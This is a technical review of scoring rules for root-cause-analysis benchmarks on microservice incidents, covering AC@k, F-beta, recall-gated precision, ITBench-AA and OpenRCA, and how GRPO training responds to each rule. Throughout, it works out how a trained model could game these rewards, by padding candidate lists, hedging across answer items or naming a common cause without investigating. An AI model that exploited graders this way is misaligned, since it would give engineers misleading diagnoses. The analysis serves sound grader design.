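The assumption that a person checks the entries is wrong when a program acts on the diagnosis automatically. Some repair systems don't take a list. *E2E-REME* (2026) describes one that takes a diagnosis report, based on a single component and failure type, and writes a script to fix the fault. For a system like this, only the first entry matters. The version of RCD that reads logs and traces ranked the right service first in only 10% of the Train Ticket cases, so a program that repaired its first suspect would usually repair the wrong service.

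A program could instead repair each suspect in turn. With the list A to E, it would make 1.38 wrong repairs per incident on average, or 3.22 if the list were in reverse order. Wrong repairs can do damage on a live system. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) gives the examples of a restart that corrupts data a service is still processing, and a rollback that removes healthy capacity just as demand rises. A program that restarts a healthy service may cause a second outage, which is worse than the time an engineer would lose by checking it.

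Even a correct first entry may not be enough for a repair. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, tested this on 302 incidents in Online Boutique. The strongest language-model systems named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents but chose a valid repair in only 36.8% to 60.3%. A typical mistake was to restart a service when the real problem was that it couldn't look up another service's address. AC@1 is closer than AC@5 to what an automated repair needs, but it still doesn't measure whether the system chooses the right action.

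Lists are less risky in code repair, because a program can test a patch before anyone uses it. Older repair tools tried the ranked locations one by one, and *You Cannot Fix What You Cannot Find!* (2018) found that the bugs they fixed correctly tended to have the faulty code higher on the list. Newer agents depend less on the list. *From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) compared agents given the output of six localization methods with agents that had no such help. The success rate was lower with the help in 17 of 18 settings, and the change ranged from −4.45 to +0.40 percentage points. The agents looked at the suggested locations first, but often found the relevant code even when every suggestion was wrong. So the argument for lists can hold without a human reader, if the program can test each suspect safely.

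### When k is close to the number of services

A list of five candidates is informative only if it rules out many other services. If the true cause is on the list, the engineer can ignore 59 services in Train Ticket, but only one component in a six-component system.

Under these formulas, an investigator that guesses by listing n services in random order has an expected AC@5 of 5/n and an expected Avg@5 of 3/n (for n of at least five). Two studies ran a random method, so these values can be compared with measurements.

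| System | Candidates | AC@5 for guessing (derived) | Avg@5 for guessing (derived) | Avg@5 for guessing (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model server | 6 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.47–0.58 |
| Online Boutique | 12 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.24–0.26 |
| Sock Shop | 15 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.33–0.38 |
| Train Ticket | 64 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06–0.08 |

The measurements for the three web applications come from Pham and colleagues' 2024 study of causal methods. The poor match for Sock Shop, a demonstration store, probably arose because their random method picked from the metrics rather than the services, which favours services with many metrics.

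The six-candidate system is a cluster that runs a language model, on which Scheinert, Becker and colleagues tested RCA methods in *Beyond Microservices* (2026). One method, PDiagnose, never ranked the true component first for processor or memory faults, but its Avg@5 was 0.79 and 0.80. The highest possible Avg@5 without a correct first guess is 0.8, so PDiagnose must have ranked the true component second almost every time. When the fault was in a worker, it tended to identify the component that coordinates the workers as the cause. Scheinert and colleagues call the high Avg@5 scores less conclusive because there are so few candidates.

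A system can have fewer real candidates than services. Scheinert and colleagues injected faults only into the three workers, so an investigator that always listed those three in a fixed order would also have had an Avg@5 of 0.80, without reading any telemetry. Larger systems can have the same problem. In the first release of RCAEval's data, only five services per system are ever at fault. *Does Graph Structure Earn Its Place in Microservice Root-Cause Analysis?* (2026) reports an AC@5 of 0.997 for a ranker given the names of those five services but no telemetry.

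### When every list has the same length

Suppose a new log line raises the probability of D to 0.96 and leaves a little for each of the other services. The best list under AC@5 or Avg@5 still has five names, so an engineer would see five names whether the investigator was nearly certain or had little idea. The order doesn't show the difference either. AC@5 gives the same score wherever D appears among the five. Avg@5 rewards putting D first, but A was also first when its probability was only 0.45.

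This matters because readers can learn something from the length of a list. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) studied lists made by conformal prediction. This method lists every answer that passes a threshold, which is set using cases with known answers so that the lists contain the right answer at a chosen rate. It tends to list one answer for easy cases and several for hard ones. The researchers compared these lists with lists that always had three answers and contained the right one about as often. In the main experiment, 450 people identified objects in pictures, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. Each person got one kind of list or no help.

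People were more accurate with the variable lists than with the fixed ones in all three tasks (59.1% versus 55.4% for the online comments). The benefit was largest when the variable list had a single answer. People with fixed lists also relied on them slightly too much. In the picture task, they chose an answer from the list 97% of the time, although they knew that only about 94% of the lists contained the right one.

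The variable lists were also shorter on average, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the benefit came from length as a signal of confidence. Cresswell and colleagues also didn't tell participants which answers the model rated most likely, whereas a ranked list of causes includes that information. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) found more mixed results in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. For easy images, variable lists were no better than a single answer or a fixed list, and sometimes worse. They had some advantage for images unlike the model's training images, especially when the lists were short.

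Even an honest variable-length list leaves out the probability of each cause, which an engineer could use. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that there is no single best way for a person to act on such a list. If an investigator names service A and then service B, their probabilities could be 0.90 and 0.05, or 0.50 and 0.45. An engineer might roll back A at once in the first case, but would be wise to check both services in the second.

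## Charging for wrong candidates

AC@5 and Avg@5 subtract nothing for a wrong name, so the best list under either always has five entries. Other scoring rules penalize wrong names. The expected scores below are for the twelve-service example, with one true cause and the same posterior as before (A 0.45, B 0.20, C 0.12, D 0.08, E 0.05, and 0.10 split among the other seven). Like the other best lists in this section, they are derived from the formulas, not measured.

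| List submitted | Fixed cost of 0.10 | Fixed cost of 0.15 | F1 | F2 | Recall-gated precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| A, B | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| A, B, C | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| all twelve | −0.20 | −0.80 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Best list | A, B, C | A, B | A | A, B, C | A |

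The rules in all five columns penalize the full list heavily. They also make investigation more valuable. A search that established the cause would raise the best expected score by 0.43 to 0.55, depending on the rule, compared with 0.10 under AC@5. But the best number of names to submit also depends on the rule, and each rule fails in a different way.

### A fixed cost per candidate

The simplest rule gives 1 if the true cause is on the list and subtracts a cost c for every name submitted:

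expected score = (q₁ − c) + (q₂ − c) + … + (qₙ − c)

As before, q₁ is the probability that the first entry is the cause, and so on. Each name adds its probability minus c to the expected score, so the investigator should list a service only if its probability exceeds c. A, B and C qualify at c = 0.10, but only A and B do at c = 0.15. If the new log line from the earlier example raises D to 0.96, D is the only name left at either value of c. The engineer can therefore infer something about how sure the investigator is from the length of the list.

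The right value of c depends on how much harm a false lead does. Suppose the right name saves an engineer V minutes and a wrong one wastes L minutes. A service with probability p of being at fault is worth listing if pV > (1 − p)L, which rearranges to p > L/(V + L), so c should be L/(V + L). If a false lead takes 5 minutes to rule out and the right name saves 45, c is 5/50, or 0.10. If a program restarts every service on the list, and a wrong restart does as much harm as a right one does good, c is 0.5. That program should restart nothing in the twelve-service example, because even A is more likely to be healthy than faulty.

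V and L are hard to measure. Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) point out in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* that checking a diagnosis during an incident can require a repair action, which is risky. In Traversal's *ORCA-Bench*, a vendor's test of on-call investigation, the weakest model proposed an implausible cause in roughly 40% of incidents. Traversal notes that wrong diagnoses cause delay and also reduce confidence in automated systems.

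Wrong candidates also differ in how far they are from the true cause. *AgentEval* (2026) traces errors back through the steps of language-model workflows and identifies the wrong step 28% of the time. In 72% of those mistakes, the wrong step was at most one link away from the true one, whereas a randomly chosen step would have been 2.8 links away on average. An engineer who starts near the fault may find it quickly, so a single value of c penalizes near misses too heavily. But for a program that restarts the first service on the list, a near miss is as bad as any other wrong candidate.

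A flat charge also treats every wrong name as if somebody will check it. As the example of service E showed, a low entry becomes more probable once an engineer has ruled out the names above it. With the 5- and 45-minute figures above, all twelve services are worth listing for an engineer who reads in order and stops at the cause, because even the first of the seven unlikely ones has a one-in-seven chance of being the cause when the engineer reaches it. A flat charge of 0.10 keeps nine of the twelve off the list. A grader could allow for this by charging only for wrong names above the true cause, or for every name if the cause is missing. The flat charge suits a team that investigates all the suspects at once, or a program that acts on all of them.

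The rule's main failure is that it can favor an empty list. If no service has a probability above c, the best answer is to name nothing and score 0. That may be sensible in a finished product, but during training, a model that is rarely right at the start could learn to submit nothing, and GRPO can't correct this once every answer in a group is empty. Requiring at least one name avoids this. If c is too low, the incentive to hedge returns. At c = 0.01, the best list has all twelve services and an expected score of 0.88.

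### F1 and F-beta

F1 combines recall with precision, which here covers every submitted name and not just the first k. F1 is a special case of F-beta, in which a number b sets how much recall matters:

F-beta = (1 + b²) × precision × recall / (b² × precision + recall)

F1 has b = 1 and weights the two equally, while F2 has b = 2 and favours recall. If there is one true cause and it is among n submitted names, precision is 1/n and recall is 1, so the score is

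(1 + b²) / (b² + n)

A list that omits the cause scores 0, while a list of three that contains it scores 2/4 under F1 and 5/7 under F2. Each value in the table is the score a list earns if it contains the cause, multiplied by the chance that it does. Listing A alone narrowly scores highest under F1, with 0.45 against 0.43 for A and B. Under F2, the highest-scoring list is A, B and C.

Adding a name raises the expected score if the name's probability is greater than the current expected score divided by 1 + b². Under F1, the threshold for B is 0.45/2, or 0.225, so adding B at 0.20 lowers the expected score. Under F2, the threshold is 0.45/5, or 0.09, so adding B raises it. The threshold is then about 0.108 for C, whose probability of 0.12 is high enough, and 0.11 for D, whose probability of 0.08 is too low.

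Unlike c, the F-beta threshold isn't fixed. It falls when the investigator is less certain, which makes shotgun listing worthwhile again. Suppose the investigator has learned nothing and gives each of the twelve services a probability of 1/12. Under F1, naming one service has an expected score of 0.083 and naming all twelve has 0.154, so the investigator does best by listing everything. Both scores are low, so there is still plenty to gain from reading the telemetry, but a model that has not yet learned to read it would get more reward for longer lists.

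Developers also have to choose b. A team can calculate c from minutes of an engineer's time, but has no direct way to convert those minutes into b. F-beta does have the advantage of staying between 0 and 1, and ORACL, a trained RCA model, uses an F-beta score as its reward.

A reward meant to discourage padding has to calculate precision by dividing by the number of names submitted. *Fault Cause Identification across Manufacturing Lines* (2025) uses F1 at a cutoff n, and divides by n even if the list is shorter. With one true cause and a cutoff of five, a single correct name has a precision of 1/5, the same as a list of five that includes it, and both get an F1 of 0.33. Empty places already count as wrong, so filling them with guesses can't lower the score. The effect is probably smaller in that study, whose test scenarios each have between 10 and 23 true causes.

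Jha and colleagues report both F1 and recall for the same runs, which shows how much you can miss by looking only at recall. They tested their agent on 35 scenarios from ITBench, an IBM benchmark of incidents in Kubernetes systems (Kubernetes is software that manages containers across many machines). Each model had three attempts at each scenario. When one successful attempt was enough to count as a success, three models had the same recall but different F1 scores.

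| Model | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 91.4 | 88.9 |
| Kimi K2 | 91.4 | 85.3 |
| Mistral Large | 91.4 | 76.6 |

Average F1 can be lower than average recall only if some lists name more candidates than there are true causes. The three models score equally well on recall, but an engineer working through Mistral Large's answers would run into more false leads.

### Recall-gated precision

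Recall-gated precision is stricter about missing causes. The score is 0 if any true cause is absent from the list, and otherwise it is the share of submitted names that are true causes. With one true cause, a list of n names that includes it earns 1/n, so

expected score = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) / n

The expected score is the average probability of the services on the list. Adding a less probable service lowers the average, so the best answer is the most probable service alone. If all twelve services are equally likely, every list has the same expected score of 1/12, so padding the list doesn't help, whereas it would raise the expected F1.

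A second name can be worth adding when there may be a second cause. Suppose A is certainly at fault and B has failed independently with probability q. Naming only A earns 1 if B is healthy and 0 if it isn't, for an expected score of 1 − q. Naming both earns 1 if B is faulty and 1/2 if it is healthy, for an expected score of q + (1 − q)/2. Naming both therefore scores higher when q is above 1/3. Under F1, q would have to be above 1/2, because naming only A still earns 0.67 when B is also faulty.

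When there is one cause, the rule hides uncertainty as much as a fixed list of five does, because the investigator submits only A whether its probability is 0.45 or 0.96. Every rule that favours a single name has this problem. The investigator could write its other suspects in a separate field that the grader ignores, but nothing in the reward would make that field accurate. A moderate fixed penalty or F2 keeps some of the uncertainty in the list itself. Alternatively, the grader could ask for probabilities and score those.

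Another objection is that an all-or-nothing rule gives a model too little to learn from. With a single true cause, F1 has the same problem, because it also gives 0 whenever the cause is missing. The gate gives the model less to learn from than F1 when an incident has several causes. Suppose there are two, and a model finds each one in 30% of its answers, independently, so it finds both in only 9%. In a GRPO group of eight answers, there is a 47% chance that none has both causes, which leaves the model nothing to learn from under the gate. The chance that no answer has either cause is only 0.3%, so a rule with partial credit would nearly always have some success to reward.

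The gate makes sense for judging a finished system, because fixing one of two independent faults may leave the service broken. For training, a developer might start with F1 or F2 and add the gate once the model often finds every cause.

### ITBench-AA

The best-known use of recall-gated precision in RCA is ITBench-AA, a version of IBM's benchmark that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis launched with IBM on 27 May 2026. It has 59 tasks, 40 public and 19 held back (Artificial Analysis, *ITBench-AA*, 2026). Each task is a snapshot of a Kubernetes incident, with alerts, events, traces, metrics, logs and a map of the system. The model inspects these files with shell commands for at most 100 turns and submits the components it identifies as responsible. It attempts each task three times, and its headline score is its average recall-gated precision over all attempts.

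Models are instructed to name the smallest set of independent causes. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the example of an exhausted memory quota, which stops Kubernetes from creating new pods and so degrades the advertising service. The correct answer is the quota alone. A model that also named the two affected components would find the cause but score only 1/3.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46% and Qwen3.7 Max with 42%. The current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, lists newer models above 50%, including GPT-5.6 Sol at 56.2%, Step 5 Preview at 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.5%.

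With 59 tasks, a difference of a point or so between models means little. If the tasks are a random sample of possible incidents, the standard error of a model's score could be as large as 6.5 percentage points (0.5 divided by the square root of 59). It would be smaller if the three attempts at a task varied independently, and comparing two models on the same tasks also removes some of the noise. A model's results do vary between attempts at the same task. In tests by Jha and colleagues, the best model with a standard agent design was right at least once in three attempts on 89% of scenarios, but right all three times on only 51%.

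At launch, the models that took more turns didn't score higher. GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per task and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) also reports 58 turns and 37% for Gemma 4 31B. Artificial Analysis attributes this to over-listing: models that investigate for too long tend to add symptoms that occurred at the same time, or the tool that injected the fault, and these count as wrong names.

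This comparison across models is not a controlled test. The models differ in much besides the number of turns, and a weaker model may take more turns because it is struggling. A score of 30% could also come from missing the true cause. To test the explanation, a researcher could give one model different turn limits, or rescore the same answers without the extra names. GPT-6 Astra now takes the fewest turns on the leaderboard, 12.9 on average, but it isn't among the top three.

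By contrast, *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an older study using a different benchmark, found that agents were generally more accurate when they reasoned for more than ten steps. The question on that benchmark tells the agent how many failures to report, so the agent has less opportunity to add extra names during a long investigation. This comparison isn't controlled either, but it suggests that longer investigations aren't necessarily harmful in themselves.

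Some of the extra names also occur only in testing. The fault-injection tool did, in a sense, start the incident, and a model that names it has read the evidence correctly. A real outage would involve no such tool, so a low score caused by naming it would be a poor indicator of how the model would perform in production.

### How GRPO changes the best list

The best lists in the table maximize the expected score, but GRPO doesn't maximize exactly that, because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose a group has only two kinds of answer, A alone and A with B, and the grader subtracts a fixed penalty c for each wrong candidate. If B is the cause, the longer answer earns more. Otherwise A alone earns more, since it avoids one penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of these differences, so over many such cases training favours adding B only if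 the probability that B is the cause is above one half, even when c is tiny.

Recall-gated precision can go wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose some answers name only A and the rest name all twelve services. In the 55% of cases where the cause isn't A, the full list scores 1/12 and A alone scores 0. The division gives this small advantage the same weight as A's large advantage in the other 45%. Training then favours the full list, even though its expected score is 0.08 and A's is 0.45. F1 has the same weakness.

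If developers leave out the division, the size of each difference matters again and both problems disappear. These derivations use groups with only two kinds of answer, and the effect would be less clear-cut in real groups, which are more varied. The derivations still show that a developer can't infer the trained behaviour from the scoring formula alone.

### A single answer, a cap or a stated number of causes

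Some graders don't need to penalize extra names because they don't accept them. *DataTrace*, for example, takes one answer per case and scores it 1 if it is the injected cause and 0 otherwise, so the best answer is the same as under AC@1. To catch lucky guesses, it also compares the places the agent examined with the accepted path to the fault.

*SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark in which faults keep arriving during a long run, allows for several causes but credits a diagnosis only if it names exactly the faulty service or services, along with the item responsible for the fault. If A is certainly a cause and B is also one with probability q, naming only A succeeds with probability 1 − q and naming both succeeds with probability q, so the agent should add B when q is above one half. Because the grader uses recorded system data and doesn't need a language model as judge, *SRE-Marathon* suggests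 its measures as training objectives. The all-or-nothing problem would be at least as severe as with recall-gated precision, because an agent that found every cause but added one wrong name would also get zero.

A cap is a gentler rule that lets the investigator submit up to k names without penalty. This protects the engineer from very long lists, but the highest-scoring strategy is still to fill every place, so a cap of five has the same effect as AC@5. A cap can still be reasonable for evaluation. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, analysed 310 ITBench runs using recall alone. They justify this by saying that the models output at most three to five names and that engineers prefer recall to F1. Average recall ranged from 12.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 75.5% for Gemini 3 Flash, so these models were clearly not exploiting the rule fully.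 But nobody had trained them on it, and a model trained on recall would have an incentive to fill all five places.

OpenRCA fixes the length of the candidate list. It has 335 failures from a telecom system, a bank and an online market. Each question gives a half-hour window and the number of failures in it. The answer must give one or more of the faulty component, the reason and the start time. For their headline accuracy, Xu and colleagues award one point if every requested item is correct and zero otherwise.

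In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, Gopal and Krishnan (2026) give each case credit for every correct item, counting a start time as correct if it is within 60 seconds of the true time. If an answer has the wrong number of causes, the whole case scores zero. They report both the share of cases with every item right (the Full Score) and the average credit (the Partial Score).

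Stating the number of failures makes hedging with extra names pointless, since a second name for a single failure would forfeit all credit. But it gives the investigator information that an on-call engineer usually lacks. A slow checkout page could result from one fault or two, and deciding which is part of the diagnosis. A system that does well on OpenRCA may still list too many causes when nobody tells it how many to look for.

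With partial credit, an investigator can also hedge across the items of a single answer. Suppose the investigator believes one of three things happened: a processor overload in payment (probability 0.40), a network delay in shipping (0.32) or a network delay in cart (0.28). The answer must name the component and the reason, each worth half a point.

| Answer | Chance that both items are right | Expected partial credit |
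|---|---|---|
| Payment, processor overload | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Shipping, network delay | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Payment, network delay | 0 | 0.50 |

Under partial credit, the answer with the highest expected score is network delay in payment, a combination the investigator knows is false. The grader scores the component and the reason separately, and payment is the most probable component while network delay is the most probable reason. An engineer who followed this answer would look for a network fault in payment, where there isn't one. Giving credit only when both the component and the reason are right removes the incentive to submit it.

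Xu and colleagues give partial credit less weight because a model can guess one item correctly by chance. They calculate that random guesses would get the reason right 11.1% of the time, the component 4.9% and the start time 3.3%. The chance of guessing several items correctly is much smaller.

All-or-nothing credit can also be misleading. When Gopal and Krishnan ran RCLAgent, which names components but not reasons or times, it identified the right component in 8 of 70 cases. None of those eight questions asked for the component alone, so RCLAgent's Full Score was zero. A model trained on this score would have received no reward for those eight diagnoses.

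The two scores can also rank systems differently. Gopal and Krishnan tested several versions of their system, all using GPT-5.2, on 78 cases from one deployment of the online market. One version had a direct instruction to diagnose the failure, and another had a fixed five-step procedure plus handwritten rules.

| Version | Full Score | Partial Score |
|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction, no rules | 28.2 | 39.3 |
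| Five-step procedure, hand-written rules | 24.4 | 45.6 |

The first version leads on complete answers by only three cases, so the reversal may be due to chance. But the choice of score would still change which version a developer picks and what behavior a model learns in training.

### Duplicates and broad names

Any rule that penalizes each wrong name depends on what counts as one name. On Kubernetes, the payment program may appear as a pod, as the deployment that creates the pod and as a service that other programs call. An investigator that lists all three has made one suggestion. If payment is the root cause and the grader counts each of its names as a separate correct answer, the duplicates can inflate the list's precision. A list with payment's three names and one wrong name, shipping, would have a precision of 3/4 instead of 1/2.

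ITBench-AA handles this by merging equivalent names into groups before scoring and counting each group once. A language model matches each submitted name to the recorded components, but it doesn't decide the score. *Fault Cause Identification across Manufacturing Lines* uses a simpler method. It gives credit for a cause only the first time it appears, though later repeats still take up places in the list. Under the ITBench-AA rule, extra names for the same component carry no penalty, which seems fair because they don't give an engineer another component to check.

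Broad names are harder to deal with because one entry can cover many possible causes. An investigator could blame "the network", for example, or the machine on which a dozen pods run. ITBench-AA counts a name as wrong if it doesn't match a recorded component, so a vague name doesn't help there. It is more likely to help with graders that give credit for coarser answers.

*CTBench* (2026), a benchmark of faults in telecom networks, uses a graded scale of this sort. An exact label scores 1, a label of the same subtype 0.8, one from the same technical domain 0.6, and one from the same broad family 0.4. Suppose one label has a probability of 0.40 and is unrelated to the others, while three labels of a single subtype have 0.20 each. The expected score is 0.40 for naming the most probable label and 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.40, or 0.52, for naming any of the other three. The scale therefore favors a label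 that shares its subtype with other plausible labels, even though another label is twice as likely to be right.

That could suit an engineer whose first job is to decide which specialist to call, but it is a poor reward for a system that must name the exact fault. *CTBench* avoids the problem by judging success by exact labels and using the scale only to analyse failed attempts.

A grader can also use a language model to check for over-listing. In *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark that runs agents on live systems, the judge answers yes-or-no questions about the diagnosis, including whether it avoids blaming components that played no part in the fault. This question belongs to a group that makes up a third of the diagnosis score. It can catch broad accusations that a program comparing names might miss. But an agent fails the question by blaming one uninvolved component, and blaming five more doesn't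 lower its score on that question any further.

OpenRCA has the strictest protection against broad names. It gives the investigator a list of every permitted component and reason, and the answer must come from that list, so every entry is at a level the grader recognises. But the list also narrows the search. For the bank system it has only 14 components and eight reasons, and a model can choose among them without reading any logs.

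## Guessing the most common fault

An investigator can guess a cause without reading any telemetry. The chance of guessing correctly depends on the number of candidates and how often each is at fault in the test cases.

### What chance earns

A random ranking of N services has a k/N probability of including the true cause in the first k entries, which gives the expected Avg@5 of 3/N stated earlier. Dummy, the random method in the 2024 study by Pham and colleagues, matched this score on Online Boutique but exceeded it on Sock Shop and Train Ticket.

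The scores support the earlier explanation that Dummy picks metrics, not services. On synthetic data, where each candidate is a single graph node, it scored 0.30 with ten nodes and 0.06 with fifty, exactly 3/N for N nodes. In a real system, its expected Avg@5 for faults in a service with m of the system's M metrics is roughly 3m/M. The larger version of Sock Shop has 46 metrics for 15 services, about three each, but for faults in a service with five or six metrics, Dummy would score 0.33 to 0.39, about what it actually scored. The same reasoning fits Train Ticket. The mismatch would therefore disappear if the experimenters had mostly injected faults into services with more metrics than average, though this explanation is an inference from the metric counts.

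Many published methods did little better than Dummy. The table shows Avg@5 averaged over five fault types, with RCD and BARO given the exact time of the failure. PC and fGES infer a graph of causes from the metrics, and PageRank then ranks the metrics by their links in that graph.

| Method | Online Boutique | Train Ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| fGES with PageRank | 0.27 | 0.06 |
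| PC with PageRank | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| RCD | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| CausalRCA | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| BARO | 0.91 | 0.83 |

Small leads over Dummy mean very little, because each system has only 25 cases of each fault type. On 25 Online Boutique cases, a method whose answers were unrelated to the cause would score 0.25 on average, with a standard error of about 0.07. PC with PageRank scored 0.34 on processor faults, which could easily be luck.

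Random guesses are also more likely to include the cause when the investigator gets a hint. OpenRCA's online market has 6 machines, 40 pods and 10 services that could be at fault. Three random guesses include the cause 5% of the time, but 50% of the time if the investigator knows the fault is in a machine. Gopal and Krishnan tested a rule that picks the largest anomalies. When they gave it only the metrics for the right level (machine, pod or service), the true component was in the top three in 64.3% of cases, compared with 14.3% without that help.

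Xu and colleagues subtracted chance from their OpenRCA results. Their agent named the right component 18.0% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 13 percentage points above chance. With Llama 3.1 it did slightly worse than chance, because it often failed to finish the task. They calculated chance as if all permitted answers were equally common. If some are more common, a guesser who knows which ones can score above that level.

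### The same five names every time

RCAEval shows how much such knowledge can raise a score. In two of its three datasets, Pham and colleagues injected every fault type equally often into just five services per system. An investigator that submitted those five names in the same order every time would rank the cause first in a fifth of the cases, second in another fifth, and so on. Its AC@1 through AC@5 would be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, and its Avg@5, the mean of these, would be 0.6.

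These values are derived rather than measured, though the AC@5 of 0.997 for a ranker given only the five names comes very close. The table compares them with published results for Train Ticket in the second dataset.

| Answer | AC@1 | AC@3 | Avg@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 services in random order (derived) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The five services in a fixed order (derived) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
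| TraceRCA | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| PDiagnose | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| RCD with logs and traces | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| CIRCA, metrics only | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| CausalRCA | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| MicroRank | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| RCD, metrics only | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| CIRCA with logs and traces | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

The same comparison included three more methods. BARO does better than the fixed list. Its AC@1 was 0.67 when Hu and colleagues reran it on these cases, and AC@3 and Avg@5 can't be lower than AC@1 when each case has one cause. A version of BARO that also uses logs and traces had an AC@1 of 0.69. MicroCause scored at most 0.44 on any fault type, so the fixed list does better on AC@3 and Avg@5.

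On Avg@5, the fixed list beats seven of the eleven methods without using any telemetry. It also comes close to beating an eighth, TraceRCA, if that method's 17 crashed cases count as zero, which lowers its Avg@5 to about 0.62. On AC@1, however, the fixed list scores less than a third as high as TraceRCA or BARO.

The comparison is unfair to the published methods in one respect, because they ranked up to 64 services from the telemetry of a single incident, without using the recorded causes of other incidents. Knowing the five names raises the Avg@5 of a pure guess from 0.05 to 0.60. But a model in training could learn the names, because its reward depends on the recorded causes. If the training cases came from one system in random order, all five services would have appeared as causes after about 11 cases on average. Knowing them would still help in the test if the test cases came from the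 same system.

Avg@5 would then reflect only part of what the model learned about diagnosis. Suppose it used the evidence to put the right service first in half the cases, and always filled the other places with the remaining four names. Its AC@1 would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, but its Avg@5 would rise only from 0.60 to 0.75.

### First answers that hardly change

A method can also give nearly the same answer every time without having information about which causes are common. BARO did this on the second release of Online Boutique, where the database's disk activity topped its list in 77 of 90 cases. Its AC@1 there was low, at 0.144, which means 13 correct first answers. Something else topped the list in 13 cases, so BARO may have been right in all of them. On Sock Shop, Hu and colleagues found the same kind of metric in first place in 81 of 90 cases, with an AC@1 of 0.067 and an AC@3 of 0.956.

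BARO's constant first answer was usually wrong, and it used the evidence to rank the other candidates, so this isn't base-rate guessing. An engineer who knew the system would soon learn to skip the first entry, but a program that tried to repair the first candidate would keep working on a healthy database. If AC@3 were the reward, training would do little to correct this habit in a model.

A software error can also produce a constant list, as it did when CausalRCA and CIRCA ranked candidates in the input file's column order. CIRCA's AC@1 of 0.22 on the affected tables is close to the 0.20 that any fixed first answer scores if it is one of the five injected services. The error also made CausalRCA appear to beat CIRCA by 0.184 over all the Online Boutique cases in the first release. After Hu and colleagues repaired the input, CausalRCA was 0.056 behind.

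Some scores in the 2024 study also look as if they came from a fixed list. One group of methods ranks metrics by how often a random walk through the inferred graph visits them. Five of these methods build their graphs differently, yet on the larger Sock Shop dataset they matched one another's Avg@5 scores to two decimals for every fault type. A sixth, which uses the FCI algorithm, scored 0.48 on all five fault types.

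A fixed list would produce this pattern, because every fault type affects the same five services equally often. A list that starts with three of those services has an Avg@5 of (1 + 0.8 + 0.6)/5, or 0.48. The averages aren't enough to prove that the FCI method gave the same list every time, but a method may score well above Dummy's 0.37 without using any of the evidence.

A language model's instructions can cause it to repeat an answer. In one test on the online market, Gopal and Krishnan told a model to follow a five-step procedure that favoured the earliest anomaly. The model placed 44% of its start times on the edge of the half-hour window, where no injected fault can begin. When they instead told it directly to diagnose the failure, it placed 24% there. On a second deployment of the same system, removing only the preference for the earliest anomaly reduced the share from 53% to 15%.

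### How common each cause is

When some causes are more common than others, the best fixed list ranks them from highest to lowest base rate. Its expected AC@k is the sum of the first k base rates. This is the formula from the twelve-service example, with base rates in place of posterior probabilities.

Some root causes are more common than others in OpenRCA, though the differences seem moderate. Xu and colleagues cut 1,753 failure records to 412 to bring the three systems closer in size, but this doesn't equalise the causes within a system. Some base rates for the bank system can be estimated from *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026). Each of the bank's four Tomcat web servers is the root cause in 8% to 15% of the incident windows that contain its routine memory-cleaning logs, and most windows probably contain them. For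 the components IG01 and IG02, the range is 7% to 14%.

Always naming the Tomcat server that is most often at fault could be right about 15% of the time, twice the 7% expected if all 14 of the bank's possible root-cause components were equally likely to be at fault. This constant guess might do better than choosing the component with the largest anomaly score, which was the true cause in only 8% of the bank's incidents.

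Some types of fault are also more common than others in OpenRCA. Hu and colleagues kept only the types that all of OpenRCA's systems share (processor and network faults) and gave them equal weight. This changed which method was ahead in 3 of 12 comparisons between published methods, but all three differences were small enough to be noise. The same adjustment changed nothing in RCAEval, where the fault types were already equally common.

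We can't learn much about production from these frequencies, because OpenRCA's failures come from an annual competition and Lee and colleagues describe the bank's failures as injected. *CTBench* is probably closer to the real mix of failures. Its 126 diagnosis tasks cover 17 types of root cause, and its developers left the counts uneven so that failures that are common in operation are also common in the benchmark.

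Real base rates are useful to an engineer. If the same disk fills up every month, it makes sense to check it early. But the fault frequencies a model learns from an injection plan would be wrong for a live system. Even correct base rates don't help an engineer find a rare fault, which may be the kind engineers need the most help with.

### How training can settle on a frequent answer

In the earlier example, payment is the cause in a third of the cases. Suppose the reward is AC@1 and, early in training, the model's investigations find the cause 20% of the time, whatever the cause is. Naming payment without investigating then earns 0.33 on average, while investigating earns 0.20.

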